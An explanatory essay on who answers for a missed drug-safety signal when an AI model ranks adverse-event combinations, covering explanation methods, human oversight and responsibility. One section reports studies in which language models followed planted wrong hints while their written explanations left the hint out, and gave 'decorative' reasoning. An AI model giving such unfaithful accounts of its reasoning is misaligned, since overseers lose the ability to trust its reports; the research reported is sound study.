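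In June the model ranks the combination of the new tablet and liver damage 240th, with the reason "Few reports, and other causes are likely." The ratio is 2.4, so the old list would have included it. In November the Portuguese authority finds the signal in EudraVigilance. By then 14 more patients have had serious liver damage, and one has died. The authority asks the QPPV why the company missed the signal.

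### Four things the QPPV may lack

People who call a model a "black box" may mean any of four different problems:

| What the QPPV may lack | In the missed signal | Can the company get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal workings | How billions of numerical weights turned the reports into a rank | Rarely, and the numbers would tell the QPPV little |
| A true account of why it gave one output | Which facts in the reports put the combination in 240th place | Partly, by changing the reports and running the model again |
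| Evidence of its error rates | How many earlier signals it would have ranked below 100th | Yes, from old data, though signals are few |
| The power to change or stop it | Whether the QPPV could have brought back the old list | Yes, through job descriptions, software settings and contracts |

A company can have one of these without the others. If a vendor published all its model's weights, the model would no longer be secret, but nobody could tell from the weights why it assigned a particular rank. A short set of rules is easy to read, but the company may never have tested whether it finds signals. A QPPV may have excellent error figures but no authority to act on them.

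A model can also be only partly opaque. According to Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem*, an FDA official told a meeting that people typically understand some things about a model and not others. The company knows, for example, which reports its model read in June, what instructions it had and how it ranked every other combination.

### The case for requiring explanations

Accounting for a decision means giving reasons that someone else can check and dispute. The fact that a model finds most signals is a reason to use it, but it doesn't explain why the model ranked this tablet 240th, which is what the authority and the dead patient's family want to know. *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for doctors and pharmacists, who cannot easily tell whether they could justify following a recommendation when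 the reasons behind it are unclear.

Explanations can also reveal errors that tests miss. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026) warns that a model may predict new uses for drugs accurately by relying on a shortcut, such as how popular a drug is in the literature. A model that ranks safety signals using that shortcut would do well on well-known past signals but badly on a new drug with little literature. Tests on past signals would therefore not reveal the problem before the company launched a new medicine.

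An authority will also want to know how the company will prevent another miss. If the company cannot identify the cause, it can only retrain the model and hope that this fixes the problem. *Beyond black boxes* (Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro, 2025) points out that most models in pharmacovigilance are designed to predict rather than explain.

In November, a true explanation of the missed signal would be valuable. If it showed that the model gives too little weight to reports translated from Portuguese, the company could correct this and rank its other medicines again. In June, the explanation would have helped much less, because nobody looked at the combination in 240th place. *When Silence Signals Safety* (2026), an editorial on AI that checks prescriptions, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct.

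Assessors could also have read the reasons for the other 1,900 combinations, which would have taken 32 hours a month at a minute each. But "Few reports, and other causes are likely" sounds like a sensible reason for a low rank, so reading it would have helped only if the assessor could tell whether it was true.

### What explanation methods deliver

CIOMS separates models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees and simple regressions, from those that need a second, "post hoc" method to explain their output. Some post hoc methods estimate how much each input feature contributed to the result. Others look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the result, or fit a simple, readable model to similar cases.

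For the Porto email, an analyst could change a few words at a time and run the classifier again. Suppose that deleting "kept in" leaves the score at 0.31, but replacing it with "admitted to hospital" raises it to 0.72. The company has learned that the classifier does not respond to a common way of describing a hospital stay. It can then search the slow queue for the same phrase and find the other patients without knowing how the weights produce this effect.

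Such explanations are approximate and can be incomplete. CIOMS therefore wants companies to validate the explanation method as well as the model. It also warns that a plausible explanation for a wrong output can make people more likely to accept it. Even a fully readable model may treat an age group unfairly without using age, if its other inputs correlate with age.

According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues argue that these methods provide "ersatz understanding" in medicine. They object that a tiny change in the input may produce a different explanation, and that a system may consist of several black boxes, as the company's process does. If the coding software had filed three liver cases under skin disorders, an explanation of the ranking would correctly show that there were few liver cases but would not reveal the coding error.

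Regulators' own staff have had mixed experiences with AI tools. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that the FDA developed for the reviewers who assess its case reports. The reviewers accepted the one that finds duplicate reports. Its developers had matched its features to the steps reviewers already followed by hand, and showed on screen which features had led to each match. After a six-month trial, most reviewers said they were likely to use it.

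They did not accept an algorithm that predicted whether a drug had caused a reaction. They wanted to see its components as well as its final classification, and saw its use of features they did not use themselves as a limitation. They also routinely drew on outside medical knowledge, which the algorithm could not do.

Explanations may not be why reviewers trusted one tool more than the other, because the tools also differed in other ways. A reviewer can confirm a duplicate quickly by comparing two reports, but nothing in a case file confirms a judgement about causality. Reviewers also doubted that the causality algorithm was accurate enough. The FDA's experience may therefore show that people trust output they can check, whether or not they know how the software produced it.

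### When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can generate an explanation of its answer when prompted, without a separate explanation method. CIOMS calls these rationales "language artifacts" that give no direct access to the model's computation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer and the explanation change too.

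One such test adds a misleading hint. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Gave the wrong answer in the hint | Mentioned the hint in its explanation |
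|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | About half the time |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Case reports contain hints too. If the doctor in Porto adds "I doubt it's the tablet", the remark may sway a model's causality assessment. The model's written reasons might cover only the timing and the blood tests, so an assessor reading them would not learn that the doctor's guess had decided the assessment.

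Results vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 models with downloadable weights and counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. In an earlier study that Young cites, the figure was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measurements are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

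Young also compared these models' answers with the working text that the models generate first. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A company should therefore store the working text if the provider makes it available, because the answer may omit the most revealing part.

Another test checks whether the stated steps affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one reasoning step at a time and reran the model. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The other 90% may still have contributed, because an answer supported by three good reasons can stay the same when one is removed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) nevertheless calls this experiment the closest thing clinical research has to a solution, and reports finding no clinical study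 that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal representations.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions given to AI models. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but a small model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, for 72.9% of such clinically meaningful changes, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

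That figure probably somewhat overstates the problem. Two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also leave out a detail that made no difference. Most of the models were small by current standards, and rates ranged from 26% to 96%.

An accurate model may still give inaccurate reasons for its answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested this on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One possible reason is that a model can recall a familiar answer without working through the problem, much as a student can memorise that sudden confusion in an elderly patient usually means delirium.

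*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites findings that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model probably does not need written steps to recognise "admitted to hospital", but it may need them to reconcile nine reports with different doses and dates, so its stated reasons could be more faithful on the harder task. Nearly all these experiments used exam questions, though, so a company has to test its own model on case reports.

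A company could add a doctor's comment, "I doubt it's the tablet", to 200 old reports and count how often the AI's assessment changes but its rationale doesn't mention the doctor's opinion. CIOMS recommends testing such rationales for faithfulness before a company accepts them as part of its audit trail. It also suggests justifications that link each claim to a passage in the source.

Links of this kind let an assessor check whether a stated reason fits the reports, while the experiments test whether that reason determined the model's output. Suppose the model had to link "other causes are likely" to the relevant passages, and only two of the nine reports on liver damage mentioned another cause. An assessor would see that the reason was wrong, but would not learn what had determined the rank. To decide whether the tablet needs investigation, the assessor needs to know whether the stated reason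 is true of the patients. The people who have to repair the model have more need to know whether that reason determined the rank.

### Human judgement is also opaque

Long before they used AI, companies relied on reasoning they could not fully inspect. Ball and colleagues write that assessing causality still depends mainly on expert judgement and "global introspection", in which an expert weighs everything in the report and reaches a conclusion without a formula. Nobody has fully set out how experts combine the facts, which is one reason the FDA found it hard to build or check an algorithm for the task.

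Experts also disagree. The three adjudicators in the study mentioned earlier all agreed on only 61% of reports, even after the researchers had reduced a five-point scale to two groups. On the other 39%, two agreed and one did not. Two adjudicators chosen at random would therefore have agreed on 74% of reports (61% plus a third of 39%). A model that agreed with one expert on 74% of the same reports would match that expert about as often as a colleague did.

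People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and when asked, almost all denied that the position had influenced them. An assessor who writes "viral hepatitis more likely" may sincerely believe it, even if a morning of false alarms contributed to the decision.

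A head of drug safety can answer for the assessors' work without being able to inspect their reasoning, because the company checks their qualifications, records their decisions, obtains second opinions and looks for patterns in their mistakes. The company can take most of the same steps with an AI model.

But human assessors have some advantages over AI. An inspector can ask an assessor a question the file does not cover, and the assessor may remember an unusual case from a previous job. Assessors' mistakes also vary, whereas a single model can make the same error on all 2,000 combinations.

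A model is easier to retest than a human assessor. In November the company can change one fact in the June reports, run them through the same version of the model again, and see whether the rank changes. It cannot do this with an assessor, who now knows that a patient died.

Niklas Norén heads research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization on drug monitoring. In the centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, he adds that AI should be compared with people working under real conditions, when they are hungry, bored or distracted. An assessor working through 600 alerts a month might also have dismissed the liver combination in June. But the company can hardly claim that unless it knows how many real signals its assessors dismissed from the old list.

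### Tested performance and the comparison with drugs

Hauben (2022) asked drug-safety specialists in the title of an article, *Do we need explainability?* The usual argument for answering no is that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work and monitoring has shown what harm they do. The FDA official quoted by Pink Sheet gave the example of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes monitoring medical AI after launch in much the same way as drugs.

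The argument is particularly strong in pharmacovigilance because QPPVs routinely defend conclusions about drugs on the basis of observed results, so it would be odd for them to reject the same kind of evidence about software. Requiring readable models could also lead to deaths if an opaque model would have found signals months earlier than a simple one.

In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén says he once thought signal detection needed explainability, because the task is ambiguous and a person has to interpret the output. He still leans that way, but now thinks explainability may be unnecessary if a high proportion of the case series a model highlighted in the past turned out to be signals.

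That proportion measures how useful the top of the list is, but not how many signals, like the liver signal, are further down. To estimate that number, the company has to run the model on old data and see where it would have ranked signals that people later confirmed. Suppose the company has confirmed 12 signals in recent years and the model ranks 11 of them in the top 100. The catch rate is then 92%, but with so few signals the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%.

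The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because missed signals are harder to discover than harmful drugs. Doctors report some of the patients a drug harms, but no similar report shows that a signal was missed. The company learned of this missed signal only because an authority was looking at the same data. A supplier may also replace a language model between January and June, while a drug's active substance stays the same.

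Routine sampling would probably not have helped. If assessors had also reviewed 50 random combinations from below the top 100 each month, they would have had about a one in eight chance of seeing the liver combination between June and October. Having a person review every new report of serious liver damage, whatever rank the model gave it, would have been more effective.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a strong case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Assessors make the final decision on the 100 combinations they review, so the company might say that its tool only supports them, but the model's rank is the final decision on the other 1,900.

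If the company had relied on test results, the QPPV could partly answer the authority by explaining how the company tested the model, what miss rate it expected, and why it accepted that rate. The answer would be much weaker if nobody had compared the model with the old list before discarding the list.

### Blame without control

Some critics think the real purpose of the QPPV role is to absorb blame, whatever the QPPV can explain. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the title term for people in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France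 flight 447, where attention centred on the operators' mistakes although the design of the systems had shaped what they could see and do.

A QPPV could easily end up in this position. The authority already has the QPPV's name, while the engineer who wrote the model's instructions works for a vendor in another country. Suppose the QPPV received a monthly count of reviewed combinations but no test results, and could not restore the old list without the head of IT. After the patient's death, the company could appoint a new QPPV and tell the authority that it had strengthened its oversight, while still using the same model to produce the next month's ranking.

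Still, a QPPV has more time to act than a pilot with seconds to react. The model ran for five months before June, long enough for the QPPV to ask how it had performed on old signals. Blaming the QPPV for the missed signal would be unfair if they had asked in February to keep the old list running and a senior manager had refused, but a QPPV who never asked would have less reason to object.

People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns its own rules and changes them during operation, nobody may have enough control to deserve the blame. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that no person is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

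One account of the missed signal, in which a patient died although everyone had acted reasonably, supports him. In this account, the vendor trained the model carefully, the company tested it, the assessors reviewed their 100 combinations and the QPPV read every report. No one could have predicted that the tablet would rank 240th.

But a person can foresee that a model will make errors without being able to predict each one, just as an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down but not which. Anyone who had read that the model ranked one of 12 old signals too low could foresee that it would miss others, and could decide whether that was acceptable without a further safeguard. Matthias's gap is therefore much smaller for errors of a kind that testing has already revealed.

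Some gap in responsibility remains. If an update made the model ignore reports that lacked the patient's age, and no reasonable test would have covered that case, it might be right to blame nobody. The company would still have to explain what happened, assess the liver reports and search for other signals the model had missed, because accountability for a result does not always require fault. The QPPV would have to help find and correct the error, but would not have to accept blame for it.

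### The decision to use the system and keep using it

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018), which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for placing responsibility with people even when a machine acts alone. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

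The company can check the tracking condition without reading the model's weights. Safety staff care more about one well-documented case of liver failure than about 20 reports of mild nausea, so the company can add a well-documented liver failure case to the June reports and see whether the combination rises in the ranking. If it stays near 240th place, the model is not responding to something that ought to matter, regardless of the reasons it gives in writing.

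The tracing condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because the same person must understand what the tool does and accept responsibility for patient safety. A QPPV's signature would not be enough if the QPPV believed that the model reviewed every combination as thoroughly as an assessor does. A data scientist who understood the tool but thought patient safety was somebody else's responsibility would not satisfy the condition either. The QPPV does not need a data scientist's knowledge, but must know that assessors never see 1,900 of the combinations, how the model performed on old signals, and which medicines the test did not cover.

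On this view, the authority should ask the QPPV what the company knew when it dropped the old list, who accepted that only 100 combinations would reach a person, and what the QPPV learned between January and November and did about it. These questions concern choices that people had time to think about, and people can answer them even if nobody can explain the rank.

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape* (2026) warns against equating explainability with accountability. It says it should remain clear who is responsible for reviewing, rejecting, escalating and acting on AI-generated signals. The practical test in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* is whether the audit trail and validation evidence justify acting on an output.

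One objection is that this lets companies off too lightly, because a committee could make one careful decision in January and treat every later failure as an accepted risk. Continued use therefore has to count as a decision too. If the company launches a new medicine in March, the January test no longer covers everything the model ranks, and someone has to decide whether to keep using the model for that medicine.

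Hindsight causes the opposite problem, because after a death a limit of 100 combinations looks reckless, even though a limit of 250 might have left too little time to assess any of them properly. An authority can judge the decision fairly only if it knows what the company had compared at the time. Explanations of how the model works also help an authority judge the company's decisions. If an analysis in April had shown that the model gave little weight to translated reports, leaving the model unchanged in May would have been much harder to defend.

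In the example, the company could have kept producing the old list alongside the model's for the first six months. At ten minutes per combination, reviewing all 600 would have taken 100 hours a month, and the liver combination would have appeared in June with its ratio of 2.4. Suppose the head of drug safety ended the parallel run in March to save those hours, after a single comparison in which both lists led to the same confirmed signals. The authority can ask why one comparison seemed enough and whether the QPPV objected.
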